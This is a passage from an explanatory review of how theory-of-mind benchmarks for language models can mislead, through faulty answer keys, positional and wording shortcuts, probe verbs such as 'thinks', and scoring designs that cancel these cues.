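The other 351 questions did not necessarily have wrong answers, since the participants had no tutorial and some must have been careless. Kim and colleagues looked through the questions below the threshold and report only that they "often" contained incoherent stories or debatable answer options. Still, the loss of more than half the sample is hard to reconcile with the original reviewers' judgement that over 90% of the stories followed the intended structure, although a story can follow that structure and still leave the answer open.

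In the top row, people agreed less about the true-belief version, which ought to be easier. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) removed 50 BigToM questions of this true-belief type because the stories left out the event on which the answer depended. This fault may explain part of the difference. Suppose Noor's story left out the sentence about the coworker swapping the milk. In the false-belief version the answer would still be "oat", since Noor was not supposed to notice the swap. In the true-belief version the expected answer would be "almond", but nothing in the story would support it.

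Kim and colleagues did not compare scores before and after filtering. On the 249 questions that remained, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 98% when answering directly, Llama 3.3 70B scored 96% and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 94%. Chung and colleagues tested 12 other models on 1,200 BigToM questions without an agreement filter, and the models scored between 74% and 89%. GPT-5.6-Luna, which is much more recent than GPT-4o, scored 85%. The gap does not measure the effect of the bad questions, because the two studies tested different models and half of the 1,200 questions were controls. But it suggests that errors in an unfiltered BigToM score should not all be attributed to the model.

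Keeping only the questions on which nearly everyone agrees removes some hard but sound questions along with the faulty ones, because questions with that much agreement tend to be easy. Most models score above 94% on the remaining questions, which makes it hard to distinguish between the models.

### Common sense against the answer key

In MMToM-QA, the benchmark about people searching for things at home, some objects were in unlikely places, such as a remote control in a fridge. A reader would assume that someone looking for a remote control does not expect to find it in a fridge, but the answer key might require the person to believe it is there. Kim and colleagues therefore replaced the names of rooms and objects with letters in the 200 questions they used, so that a person might look for "Object E" in "Room C".

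This removes the conflict, but also the knowledge that people normally use to understand each other. Somebody who opens a fridge is probably looking for food, but the name "Object E" supports no such inference. Kim and colleagues changed all 200 questions at once and did not report scores with the original names, so the effect of the change is unknown. Putting the remote control in a drawer would have avoided the problem and kept the story realistic, though it would have meant rebuilding the scenes.

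### Accepting several answers, or "unknown"

When a story allows more than one answer, the key can list them all, as Nickel and colleagues do with their sets of acceptable beliefs. They also require the whole chain of beliefs to be valid, so a model gets no credit for switching between readings partway through. Longer lists make guessing easier, though. If two of four options are acceptable, a random guess succeeds half the time instead of a quarter.

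The possible answers should also include "unknown". It is the correct answer in four of the six rows in the table about Priya, and a test that offers only "biscuits" and "buttons" cannot accept it. In Sclar and Kumar's study, GPT-3.5 scored 1%, 0% and 48% on three sets of new stories, and they attribute the low scores to its refusals to answer. It would reply, for instance, that the text did not reveal where Bob thinks Alice will search. The update rule did settle the answer in these stories, so the refusals were probably mistakes. But a scorer who counts every refusal as an error cannot tell whether the model failed to track a belief or correctly identified a gap in the story. Recording refusals separately would at least show which questions to reread.

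### Independent human labels

The most direct way to check an answer key is to have people answer the questions without seeing it. Chung and colleagues did this with a sample of questions from nine theory-of-mind benchmarks. Three of the researchers answered from the story alone and could also choose "multiple", "none" or "uncertain". On the 270 questions that all three answered, pairs of researchers agreed 82.5% of the time on average.

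Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. A common correction is the kappa statistic:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chung and colleagues report a kappa of 0.751, which implies a chance agreement of about 30%. Three trained people with plenty of time still disagreed fairly often, although many of the questions were about emotions or intentions rather than false beliefs.

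In a follow-up, all three answered 249 questions, and at least two chose the same single option on 219 of them, which matched the published answer every time. This is limited evidence that the answer key is correct, because all 249 were questions that one of the tested models had already answered correctly. Faulty keys are more likely among the questions that models get "wrong", so a check for them should start there.

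Human agreement can also help explain a low model score. *CogToM* (2026) plots, for each task, the percentage of questions on which two experts agreed against the average accuracy of models. The two figures are close on most tasks. Where the experts often disagreed, a low model score may reflect ambiguous questions. On some tasks, however, the experts agreed on over 90% of questions and the models got only 30% to 80% right, so the models are the more likely source of the errors. *OpenToM* (2024) had three people independently label five questions for each of 100 stories, and concluded from their agreement that the questions involve little subjectivity.

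High agreement among people does not prove that the key is right. In the story about the apple and the pantry, most people rejected the key's answer and may well have agreed with one another. A report should therefore give both how often people agree with one another and how often they agree with the key.

This check matters most for altered stories, since each alteration adds new premises. Nickel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human answers for their altered stories. The six open-weight models they tested, which included Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, averaged 67% on ordinary false-belief questions when answering directly, but 35% when the character could not understand the label. The models probably made real mistakes, but without human answers, readers cannot tell how many of the lost points come from debatable answer keys.

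### Why people score 83%

In the carefully written set of 192 passages by Trott and colleagues, the 613 people who remained after exclusions chose the expected place 82.7% of the time. The key is sound if the other 17% of answers were slips, but part of it is in doubt if they came from passages that reasonable people read differently.

Pooling several people's answers to each passage can help separate these explanations. Suppose every passage is clear and each person independently has an 82.7% chance of answering correctly. The majority of three people would then be right 92% of the time (3p² − 2p³, where p = 0.827), and larger groups would do better. If most people read a passage differently from its author, adding more people makes the disagreement clearer. Each participant saw one passage, so there were only about three answers per passage, too few to identify individual bad passages.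 There were about 50 answers for each of the 12 scenarios, enough to reveal a scenario that misleads most readers.

The average human score is therefore a poor upper limit for judging models. A model that scores 83% may make quite different mistakes from people, and one that scores 95% does not necessarily understand beliefs better than an attentive adult.

Some human errors are also systematic. In 2007 Susan Birch and Paul Bloom published an experiment on the "curse of knowledge", the tendency for our own knowledge to distort our judgement of what others believe. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot describes it in a paper in Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), *ToM4AI 2026*. In the scenario, a girl puts her violin in a blue container, one of four in a row, and goes out. Her sister moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all four. Adults gave the percentage chance that the girl would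 look first in each container.

Some participants learned only that the violin had been moved to another container, while others learned which one. Knowing the true location raised the rating for that container by 11 percentage points. There was a further 15-point effect when that container was a plausible place to search because it now stood where the blue one had been. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt revisited the size of the bias in 2014, so the exact figures should not be taken as settled.

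Participants gave blue an average of only 59% to 71%, depending on what they knew. Bias may not explain all of the remainder, because the story doesn't settle whether the girl remembers the blue container or the left end of the row. An answer key of "blue" depends on her going by colour.

Yongsatianchot gave the same task to language models. GPT-5 assigned almost 100% probability to the blue container whether or not it was told where the violin was. GPT-4o averaged 43% when told only that the violin had moved and about 77% when told the new location, so the extra information helped, the reverse of the human pattern. In some answers, GPT-4o assigned 100% to the container that now stood in the blue one's old position. Yongsatianchot counts this as an error, although the story arguably allows it.

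He also asked the models to predict how the average person would answer. GPT-5 predicted 80% to 85% for blue, well above the real figures. In a test of belief tracking, people's tendency to favour the true location is a mistake that the answer key should not reproduce. If the aim is to predict what people will actually judge, their ratings are the correct answers, and GPT-5's near-certainty about blue is wrong.

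## Cues in the structure of a story, and designs that cancel them

Even when the answer key is right, a model can match it without tracking anyone's belief if the correct place tends to appear in the same part of the story. Ben's jam story, for example, names the correct place first and may name it more often than the other one, and Ben's leaving always means his belief will be false. Test designers have been trying to remove such patterns since 2019, not always successfully.

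### What the first template stories gave away

Nematzadeh and colleagues used a fixed sentence order for each of their three story types. In their answer key, "first" means the milk's original place and "second" means the place Anne moved it to.

| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | first | first | first |
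| Where is the milk really? | second | second | second |
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | second | first | second |
| Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk? | second | first | first |

A program could ignore the story type and still get 10 of the 12 combinations right, or 83%. It would answer "first" to the top and bottom questions and "second" to the two in between. To get the other two combinations right, it would only have to count the word "exited", which doesn't appear in the true-belief story, appears once in the false-belief story and appears twice in the second-order one.

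The neural networks could pick up such patterns from 10,000 training examples. In the easier version of the test, which had one story per question, the best run of each of the four networks reached 100%. The researchers then added irrelevant sentences at random points in the test stories, with a 10% chance before each sentence. Accuracy fell to between 88% and 96%, although the added sentences did not change what any character believed.

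The researchers also trained one of the networks on a wrong answer key. With the correct key, this network often failed on where Sally would look, which has opposite answers in the two false-belief stories. When both answers were made the same, its median accuracy rose to nearly 100% on every question. It learned the incorrect key more easily than the correct one, as one would expect if it was matching sentence patterns to answers.

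Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, showed that biases in the existing tests allowed a program to solve them without theory of mind. They built ToMi as a replacement, and models that had succeeded on the earlier tests failed on it. ToMi's generator discards surplus stories until the three story types are equally common. It also adds characters and sentences that are irrelevant to the answer. Adding these distractors or reordering the sentences breaks rules based on position, such as "name the place in the third sentence".

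Each ToMi story still has only two containers, so a guesser scores 50%, as *TimeToM* (2024) notes. ToMi's control questions are also easy to answer from their wording. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* that the last container is always the correct answer when the question contains "really" or "now", and that the first is correct 98% of the time when the question contains "beginning".

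These rules don't help with the belief questions, but they can raise the overall ToMi score. Chung and colleagues used 254 ToMi questions, of which 158 were controls. On the whole set, GPT-3.5 scored almost the same as Open-Jev-2B, a small model that selects from listed options instead of writing text (72.4% and 72.0%). But on the 96 belief questions alone, GPT-3.5 scored 83.3% and Open-Jev-2B scored 46.9%, slightly worse than a coin toss.

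Gandhi and colleagues also criticise ToMi for lacking control conditions. ToMi contains true-belief stories, but its generator creates each story separately, so false-belief stories are not paired with versions that differ only in what the character saw. Using equal numbers of each type limits the average score a model can get by always giving the same kind of answer. Matched pairs are more informative because they show whether the model changes its answer when only the character's knowledge changes.

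### First place, last place and most frequent place

Always naming the last place mentioned fails on a simple false-belief story, but it can do well on a test in which most characters end up well informed. In ExploreToM, Zhong and colleagues found that the last container mentioned was the correct answer to 72% of container questions. For questions about rooms, naming the only or most prominent room was correct 98% of the time. Together these two rules answered 87% of the questions.

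Such rules should fail on the ExploreToM questions that Sclar and colleagues call "interesting", whose answer depends on which character the question is about. The last-container rule gives the same answer for every character, so if a test asks an interesting question about every character, the rule must get at least one wrong.

The number of mentions can also give the answer away. Suppose Ben puts the jam in the fridge, and Clara moves it from the fridge to the cupboard. The fridge appears twice and the cupboard once, so a model that picks the more frequent word will answer correctly. Leaving out "from the fridge" makes the counts equal, but the fridge still comes first.

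Hi-ToM, by He and colleagues, spreads the correct answers through its stories so that position doesn't give them away. The first, second, third and final quarters of the stories contain 28.7%, 27.2%, 18.8% and 25.3% of them. In ToMi and the earlier template stories, by contrast, the correct answer is always one of the last two containers, or the story has only two. The wider spread also revealed a preference in GPT-4, which did better on the longest stories when the correct answer was the first or last container mentioned.

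GPT-4 also tended to repeat its first-order answer on higher-order questions. Its second-, third- and fourth-order answers matched its first-order answer 72%, 65% and 60% of the time, but the correct answers matched only 31%, 21% and 22% of the time. When the correct answers did match, GPT-4 could get the higher-order question right by answering the first-order one.

### A fixed order of exits

Hi-ToM's stories have another regularity, which the even spread of answers does not remove. Five characters enter a room together, and each in turn either moves the object or leaves it alone, then goes out. Zhong and colleagues report that always choosing the place where the object was when the outermost character left gives the correct answer to 95% of the questions, and to 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones. The outermost character is the one whose belief the question is directly about, such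 as Rosa in "Where does Rosa think Tom thinks the letter is?"

This rule can fail in a story with only two characters. Rosa and Tom are in the study, and there is a letter in the drawer. Tom leaves. Rosa moves the letter to the cabinet and then leaves too.

| Question | Correct answer | Answer by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Tom think Rosa thinks the letter is? | drawer | drawer |
| Where does Rosa think Tom thinks the letter is? | drawer | cabinet |

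Rosa knows that Tom left before she moved the letter, so she expects him to think it is still in the drawer. The rule gets this question wrong because it gives the place where Rosa herself last saw the letter. It gets the other question, about what Tom thinks Rosa believes, right because Tom left first and his idea of her belief hasn't changed since then.

More generally, suppose that characters leave one at a time, know the order in which they left, and exchange no messages. The correct answer to a nested question is then where the object was when the first of the named characters left. The outermost rule gives the same answer if the outermost character was the first of them to leave, or if the object was in that same place when the outermost character left.

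This makes the 99% figure hard to explain. According to He and colleagues, the generator chooses the names in each question at random, so the outermost of four characters would be the first to leave only a quarter of the time. If each character has an even chance of moving the object, and there are three containers, the rule should get only about half of the fourth-order questions right in a short story without messages. He and colleagues also print an example in which the rule fails. Asked where Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is, GPT-4 named the box where Jack last saw the carrot, and the researchers classed this as an error.

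The published questions may be less varied than the description suggests, or the rule that Zhong and colleagues ran may do more than they describe in their summary. The difference matters because a rule based on the first named character to leave would be the correct method for these stories, not a shortcut.

There is other evidence that models can score well on Hi-ToM without nested reasoning. After Zhong and colleagues trained a model on it, the model answered over 95% of third- and fourth-order questions correctly, but only 89.5% of first- and second-order ones. Its written reasoning was also incoherent. In one example, it worked out what the innermost character had seen and attributed the resulting belief to everyone else in the chain.

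Models that haven't trained on stories from the same generator don't seem to find a shortcut. In 2023, GPT-4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% on questions about where the object really was to just over 20% on some fourth-order questions. GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 model, answered 60.5% of the belief questions correctly in Chung and colleagues' sample of Hi-ToM. The regularity is therefore a greater concern when a model has trained on such stories.

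A generator could remove this cue by letting characters come back and by choosing questions so that, in enough of them, the inner character leaves first and the outer character then sees the object being moved.

### When leaving always means not knowing

Some tests include only characters who are unaware of something. SimpleToM is a set of short stories with questions about whether a character is aware of a fact and what she will do next. In the 200 stories that Chung and colleagues sampled for a follow-up experiment, the correct answer to the awareness question was always "no". Always answering "no" would therefore score 100%. Jev, a commercial model that selects from listed options, scored 91%, and a model called Tiny-Jev scored 3%. These scores may reflect only each model's tendency to answer "no".

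The researchers then asked Jev what the character would do. It was right 80.5% of the time when they included the awareness question as a hint, and 88.5% when they also included Jev's own answer to that question. Replacing that answer with a fixed "no" did not change Jev's choice in any story, so its accuracy stayed at 88.5%. The improvement is therefore no evidence that Jev had worked out what each character knew.

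True-belief controls solve only part of the problem. If informed characters always stay in the room and uninformed ones always leave, a model can answer Start whenever someone leaves and End otherwise. The last three rows below show ways to make this rule fail, with the fridge as the Start location and the cupboard as the End.

| What happens | Where Ben thinks the jam is | Answer by the rule |
|---|---|---|
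| Ben goes out, and Clara moves the jam | fridge | fridge |
| Ben stays and watches Clara move the jam | cupboard | cupboard |
| Ben watches Clara move the jam, then goes out | cupboard | fridge |
| Ben goes out, and Clara moves the jam and phones to tell him | cupboard | fridge |
| Ben stays but is asleep while Clara moves the jam | fridge | cupboard |

The phone call can itself become a cue. If every call in the test brings news of a move, a model can learn that "phones" means End. Some stories should therefore have Clara phone only to ask when Ben will be home. Making a feature appear equally often in each condition, so that it cannot predict the answer, is called counterbalancing.

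### The 192-passage design

Trott and colleagues counterbalanced their 192 passages for the order and number of mentions. They varied four features in each of the 12 scenarios.

| Feature | The two settings |
|---|---|
| Knowledge state | The character missed the move, or saw it |
| Probe | Explicit ("John believes the book is in the"), or implicit ("John looks for the book in the") |
| First mention | The passage names Start first, or End first |
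| Recent mention | The passage names Start last, or End last |

Each scenario has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions, one for each combination. Every passage names each place twice, so counting mentions does not reveal the answer.

A writer can change the order in which Ben's story mentions the fridge and the cupboard without changing the events. The story can open with "Ben puts the jam in the fridge beside the cupboard" or "Beside the cupboard is a fridge, and Ben puts the jam in it". Clara can then move the jam "from the fridge to the cupboard" or "to the cupboard from the fridge". All four combinations name each place twice.

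The table below shows what simple rules would score on the full set. A matched pair is two passages that differ only in whether the character saw the move. A rule gets credit for a pair only if it gives the correct answer for both passages.

| Rule | Correct when he missed the move (of 96) | Correct when he saw it (of 96) | Total | Matched pairs correct (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Start | 96 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
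| Always End | 0 | 96 | 50% | 0 |
| First place mentioned | 48 | 48 | 50% | 0 |
| Last place mentioned | 48 | 48 | 50% | 0 |
| Random guessing (average) | 48 | 48 | 50% | 24 |

More complicated rules also score 50% if they use only the scenario, probe and order of mention. The two passages in a pair share these features but have opposite correct answers, so such a rule gives both the same answer and gets exactly one right. A score well above 50%, such as GPT-3's 74.5%, must therefore come at least partly from the words that indicate whether the character saw the move.

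A model could get all 192 passages right without tracking beliefs if it had learned to associate a character's absence with the Start location. Ruling that out would require further versions, such as one in which the character is away but hears about the move.

Each new feature with two values doubles the number of versions, so ten features would require 1,024 versions of every scenario. Researchers therefore have to choose which features to cross fully and vary the rest at random.

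### Scoring matched versions together

A test with matched versions can give credit only when the model gets a whole group right. If each question has k options, someone guessing independently gets a group of n questions right with probability:

(1/k)ⁿ

With two answer options, random guessing gets every answer right 25% of the time for a pair and 6.25% of the time for a group of four. A fixed rule such as always answering "Start" does worse than guessing, because it fails every group that contains both a false-belief story and its true-belief control. Scoring BigToM in pairs, as Gandhi and colleagues did, has this practical advantage.

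Kosinski applied the idea most strictly. Each of his tasks has one false-belief story and three true-belief controls, plus a second set of four with the two possible answers swapped. Nickel and colleagues, who reused the method, describe one control in which the character has learned the truth and another in which the container is open. In the story about Sam, the bag holds popcorn but is labelled "chocolate", so a model that always repeats the label fails both of these controls. A model that favours "chocolate" fails the swapped false-belief story, where the bag holds chocolate and is labelled "popcorn".

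A model that always reported the true contents would get 14 of the 16 prompts right, or 87.5%, with no understanding of false belief. It would correctly answer all eight reality prompts and the six belief prompts in which the character knows the truth. Under Kosinski's scoring, a model passes a task only if it gets all 16 prompts right, so this one would pass no tasks.

Such strict scoring can also make a capable model look weak. A model that got each prompt right 90% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would pass only about 19% of the tasks. On the same assumption, ChatGPT-4's 75% would correspond to about 98% accuracy on individual prompts. Mistakes probably cluster in certain stories, so its actual accuracy may have been lower. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more. If 1% of prompts, also scattered at random, had a wrong key, about 15% of the tasks would be impossible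 to pass.

Other tests group different questions about the same events. *FANTOM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations that one participant leaves for a while, and asks six types of question about what that person missed. Two ask what she believes, one multiple-choice and one open-ended. Two ask for lists, one of everyone who could answer a factual question and one of everyone who knows a stated fact. The last two ask the same things about each person in turn, as yes-or-no questions.

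All six question types depend on who was present when the information came up. The strictest score requires a model to get all six right for the same piece of information. A second score leaves out the free-form belief question so that the researchers can compare models with people. A language model the researchers trained on FANToM beat people on some question types but still did much worse than people on complete sets. It had apparently learned to answer particular kinds of question without consistently tracking who knew what.

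Hi-ToM has a similar measure, joint accuracy, which counts an answer to a nested question as correct only if the model also correctly answers all the lower-order questions about the same story. GPT-4's joint accuracy fell to nearly zero on fourth-order questions, so when it answered one correctly, it had usually got an easier question about that story wrong.

### Answer options that do not betray the key

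Multiple-choice questions add cues unrelated to the order of events. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes that a random guess on Hi-ToM succeeds about 6.7% of the time, since there are 15 options. But in a one-chapter story that He and colleagues print in full, only three of the 15 containers appear in the text, so a guesser who chooses among those three has a one-in-three chance.

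The wording of an option can also give away the answer. Zhong and colleagues found that whenever one of the two options for a FANToM factual question contained the phrase "does not provide", the other option was correct. The pattern is reversed in FANToM's belief questions about information that a person missed. The correct option contains only what that person could know, so if nobody told her anything about the subject, it says she doesn't know. A model could learn to choose that option every time. Adding questions about people who heard the information would prevent this.

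Kim and colleagues did guard against another shortcut, which is to choose the option that shares the most words with the text. They wrote wrong options that closely match what the others said while the person was away. This overlap seems to have led several models in Chung and colleagues' tests to choose the wrong option. On 227 belief questions with two options each, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 24.2% and GPT-4o-mini 21.6%. Guessing would score about 50%, so these models were choosing the wrong option systematically.

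Another method is to take wrong options from the correct answers to other questions about the same text. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) describes its use in SocialIQa, a large set of questions about everyday social situations. Because each borrowed option was written as a correct answer, its style is less likely to show that it is wrong here. Unexpected-transfer stories provide such options automatically, since "cupboard" is the wrong answer when the question is where Ben believes the jam is, but the right answer when the question is where the jam actually is.

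The position of the correct option is easier to control. A designer can put the correct option in each position equally often, or ask every question with the options in both original and reversed order, as Chung and colleagues did in their experiments on supplied reasons.

For those experiments, Chung and colleagues also needed a short reason to accompany each option, and they gave GPT-6.1-Sol detailed instructions for writing them. The same instructions would work for the options themselves:

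- Write all of them in a similar style and at a similar length, about 25 to 50 words each.
- Support each wrong answer with a concrete and plausible mistake about what happened or what follows from it.
- Do not argue against the wrong answer or hint that it is wrong.
- Do not use conditional wording, such as "if she had seen it", only in the wrong ones.
- Do not mention the answer key, the option labels or which option is preferred.

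GPT-6.1-Sol then reviewed the results in a separate step. It rejected reasons that revealed the correct answer or failed to support their own answer, but only flagged small differences in length. In one set, 1,803 of 3,064 questions passed every step. Using the same model to write and review is a weakness, because it could miss patterns in its own writing that another model might learn to recognise.

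Three of the researchers independently checked the reasons for the answers to 90 questions. All three accepted the correct answer and its reason for 75 questions, but for 30 questions at least one of them also accepted a different answer and its reason. Wrong options have to be plausible, but if a second answer is defensible, the key is wrong to mark only one as correct.

Such text can have a very large effect. Chung and colleagues retested Jev on 249 questions it had previously answered correctly. It got 96.4% right without any reasons and 99.0% when each answer came with its own reason. When they swapped the reason for the correct answer with the reason for a wrong one, its accuracy fell to 25.3%, although the story, the question and the possible answers stayed the same.

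## Words for mental states as cues

The wording of the probe can also push a model towards one answer. The 192 passages by Trott and colleagues use either an explicit probe, such as "David thinks the wine is in the", or an implicit one, such as "David goes to get the wine from the". Both have the same correct answer, because David will go where he thinks the wine is. But in 2022, GPT-3 leaned towards the Start location after the explicit probe and towards the End location after the implicit one. Changing the probe moved its log odds by 2.93, more than twice as much as changing which place the passage mentioned first. Later studies found the same tendency in many other models, and in people.

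### What "thinks" suggests

Compare two sentences about Ben and his jam:

- Ben knows that the jam is in the cupboard.
- Ben thinks that the jam is in the cupboard.

"Ben knows that the jam is in the cupboard" implies that the jam is there, while "Ben thinks that the jam is in the cupboard" leaves this open. The difference remains in the negative, since "Ben doesn't know that the jam is in the cupboard" still implies that it is there, but "Ben doesn't think that the jam is in the cupboard" does not. Linguists call "know" a factive verb because it presupposes the truth of what follows, and they call "think" and "believe" non-factive.

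In conversation, "thinks" often suggests that the belief is false. Suppose Clara has moved the jam and a guest asks whether Ben can find it. If Clara answers "Ben knows where it is", the guest will assume that he can. If she answers "Ben thinks it's in the fridge", the guest will assume that it isn't there, although Clara hasn't said so.

A common explanation is a principle called Maximize Presupposition. A speaker choosing between two sentences that differ only in how much they take for granted should use the one that takes more for granted, provided everyone present accepts the extra assumption. Clara could have used "knows" if the jam were in the fridge, so her choice of "thinks" suggests that it is elsewhere.

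Alxatib and Ðurović, in *Neg-raising believe and Maximize Presupposition*, separate two conclusions a listener might draw when a speaker says "thinks" instead of "knows". The weaker is that the speaker does not take the belief to be true. The stronger, which linguists call an anti-presupposition, is that the speaker takes it to be false. Maximize Presupposition by itself supports only the weaker conclusion, since a speaker may avoid "knows" because she is unsure of the facts. A listener who assumes that the speaker knows the facts can draw the stronger one. The narrator of a false-belief scenario always knows where the object is, so readers have good grounds for taking "thinks" as a hint that the belief is false.

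The passages stop just before the place word, where the word "thinks" can affect what comes next. Kouwenhoven and colleagues expect people to use "thinks" often when someone's belief differs from what the speaker knows. A model that learned from such text may tend to follow "thinks" with a place where the object is not. In an unexpected-transfer story, that place is the Start location, which is correct only if the character missed the move.

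The true-belief control is therefore slightly odd when it ends with "thinks". If David watched Marta put the wine in the fridge, a narrator would normally write that David knows it is there. A reader who sees "David thinks the wine is in the" may wonder what the narrator has left out, and completing the sentence with "garage" would explain why the narrator chose "thinks".

### A rule that uses only the probe

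A model could ignore the story and choose Start whenever the probe contains "thinks", and End otherwise. On the 192 passages, this rule would score:

| What the character saw | Probe with "thinks" | Probe with an action | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| He missed the move | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 50% |
| He saw the move | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 50% |

The results in the last column look like guessing. In the two columns before it, the wording that works better for one kind of story works worse for the other. Reporting only the average for each belief condition would hide this crossover.

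The rule does much better on an unbalanced test, scoring 100% if every story is a false-belief scenario and every probe contains "thinks". Many false-belief tests ask where the character thinks the object is, so a high score on false-belief stories alone may be partly due to the verb.

### Forty-one models and 613 people

To find out how common the probe's effect is, Trott and colleagues (2026) estimated it separately for each of their 41 open-weight models and for the 613 people, controlling for what the character had seen and for the order of mention. Only 14 of the models (34%) responded reliably to what the character had seen, and none matched people's accuracy.

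People showed the effect too. Their coefficient was −1.02, so the odds of answering Start were nearly three times as high after "thinks" as after an action. The models' coefficients ranged from −11.67 to 1.5, with a median of −1.08 and an average of −1.6. The human coefficient fell at the 49th percentile of the models. Larger models tended to show a stronger effect.

What the character saw had a much larger effect on people than on any of the 41 models. Trott and colleagues suggest that this is because sensitivity to what a character knows could be harder to learn from text than the verb effect. The link between "thinks" and false beliefs belongs to the word itself, so a model could learn it from the contexts in which the word appears. But to work out where David believes the wine is, a reader may have to picture the scene and keep track of who was in it. On this account, exposure to language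 could explain all of the verb effect in people but only part of their sensitivity to what a character knows.

The researchers also tested seven larger models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. All seven models' answers depended on both the probe and what the character had seen, and their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%. The study left out closed models, so it can't show whether the verb effect persists in the leading systems of late 2026.

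### The crossover at four sizes of OLMo 2

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same 192 passages to 17 open-weight models from six families, the largest with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They found that, across the sample, an action probe lowered accuracy when the character had missed the move and raised it when he had seen it.

They looked most closely at OLMo 2, whose makers publish its training data as well as the model. They searched that data for the 192 passages and found none, so the models had not memorised the answers. The table gives accuracy at the end of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. (One sentence in the paper describes explicit wording as harmful to false-belief accuracy, but the figures show the opposite.)

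| Story and probe | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the move, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| Missed the move, action | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Saw the move, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Saw the move, action | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |

When the probe contained "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model's answer depended very little on what the character saw. Its score in the top row is high, but with this wording it also chose Start in 81% of the passages where the character had seen the move, so it was right in only 19% of them.

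Two differences in how often a model answers Start make the pattern easier to read:

knowledge effect = Start rate when he missed the move − Start rate when he saw it

verb effect = Start rate after "thinks" − Start rate after an action

Averaging each difference over the other feature gives these values, in percentage points:

| OLMo 2 model | Knowledge effect | Verb effect | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
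| 1B | 3 | 3 | 52% |
| 7B | 15 | 42 | 57% |
| 13B | 28 | 55 | 64% |
| 32B | 46 | 27 | 73% |

In the 7B and 13B models, the probe's wording had a much larger effect than what the character saw. In the 32B model it was the other way round. The smallest model barely responded to either and mostly answered End.

On a balanced set, overall accuracy is 50% plus half the knowledge effect, because the verb effect raises accuracy in one kind of story and lowers it by the same amount in the other. The verb effect therefore cannot explain the 32B model's score of 73%. By the same formula, the human average of 82.7% corresponds to a knowledge effect of about 65 points, assuming the participants were spread evenly over the passages.

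The 13B model's score of 64% is lower than the 74.5% that Trott and colleagues report for finished versions of the same model. The two teams tested it at different points in its training and calculated word probabilities slightly differently, so a reported score should include the training stage and the calculation method.

### Instruction and reasoning training

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions, and some train it to reason at length before answering. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared base, instruction-trained and reasoning-trained versions across their sample. Both kinds of further training raised accuracy overall but affected the crossover differently.

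Instruction training reduced the effect of the probe's wording, mainly by improving answers to action probes when the character had missed the move. Reasoning training made those answers worse and also lowered accuracy in the true-belief controls. Reasoning-trained models did best when the character had missed the move and the probe used "thinks", which is the combination a typical false-belief test uses.

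The result for reasoning models is based on next-word probabilities, which show only a model's immediate preference. The model's answer after several paragraphs of reasoning could be quite different.

### Adding and subtracting the probe's wording

The crossover shows that answers vary with the probe. In a further experiment, Kouwenhoven and colleagues tried to change the answers by altering the model's internal representations. Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these lists for pairs of passages that differed only in the probe, subtracted one list from the other, and called the average difference a "think" vector. Adding this vector while the model reads an action probe should make the model respond as if it had read "thinks", and subtracting it should do the reverse.

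They tested this on the instruction-trained OLMo 2 7B. For each of the 12 scenarios, they built the vector from the other 11, so that it could not carry information about the scenario's own answer. It worked best in layers 10 to 12, with these effects on accuracy:

| Story and probe | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the move, action | higher | lower |
| Missed the move, "thinks" | lower | lower |
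| Saw the move, action | lower | higher |
| Saw the move, "thinks" | little change | higher |

Nearly all of these results make sense if the vector pushes the model towards Start. The exception is that adding the vector to a probe that already contained "thinks" made false-belief answers worse. Accuracy on that probe was already near its maximum, and the researchers suggest that the redundant addition disrupted the model.

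The experiment is good evidence that the model's response to the probe causes part of the crossover. It is weaker evidence about the verb "think" in particular, because the paired probes, "Ed thinks the keys are in the" and "Ed goes to get the keys from the", differ in more than that verb.

The second wording may also contain a hint, because "Ed goes to get the keys from the study" sounds like a successful errand, which would require the keys to be in the study. If readers and models take it that way, the action probe pushes them towards the End location. The crossover could then come from "thinks", from "goes to get", or from both. Only a more neutral probe, such as "The first place Ed will look for the keys is the", could separate these effects.

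### A false belief for the character who moved the object

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, changed one name in each passage. The probe became "Marta thinks the wine is in the", with Marta replacing David, who may or may not have seen the wine being moved. Marta put the wine in the fridge herself, so the correct answer is "fridge" in every version.

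Near the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 13B nevertheless favoured the garage on average when the probe contained "thinks". It also leaned further towards the garage when David had missed the move, although David's knowledge has no bearing on Marta's. The probe's wording had a larger effect (3.19 in base-2 log-odds) than whether David had missed the move (1.35).

The influence of David's knowledge is the more damaging finding. The hint in "thinks" could apply to Marta as well as to David, and might affect human readers somewhat, but it doesn't explain why David's absence should make Marta seem less likely to know where she put the wine. The model apparently detected that someone in the story held a false belief but didn't reliably attribute it to the right person. The researchers ran this version only on models, so there is no human figure for comparison.

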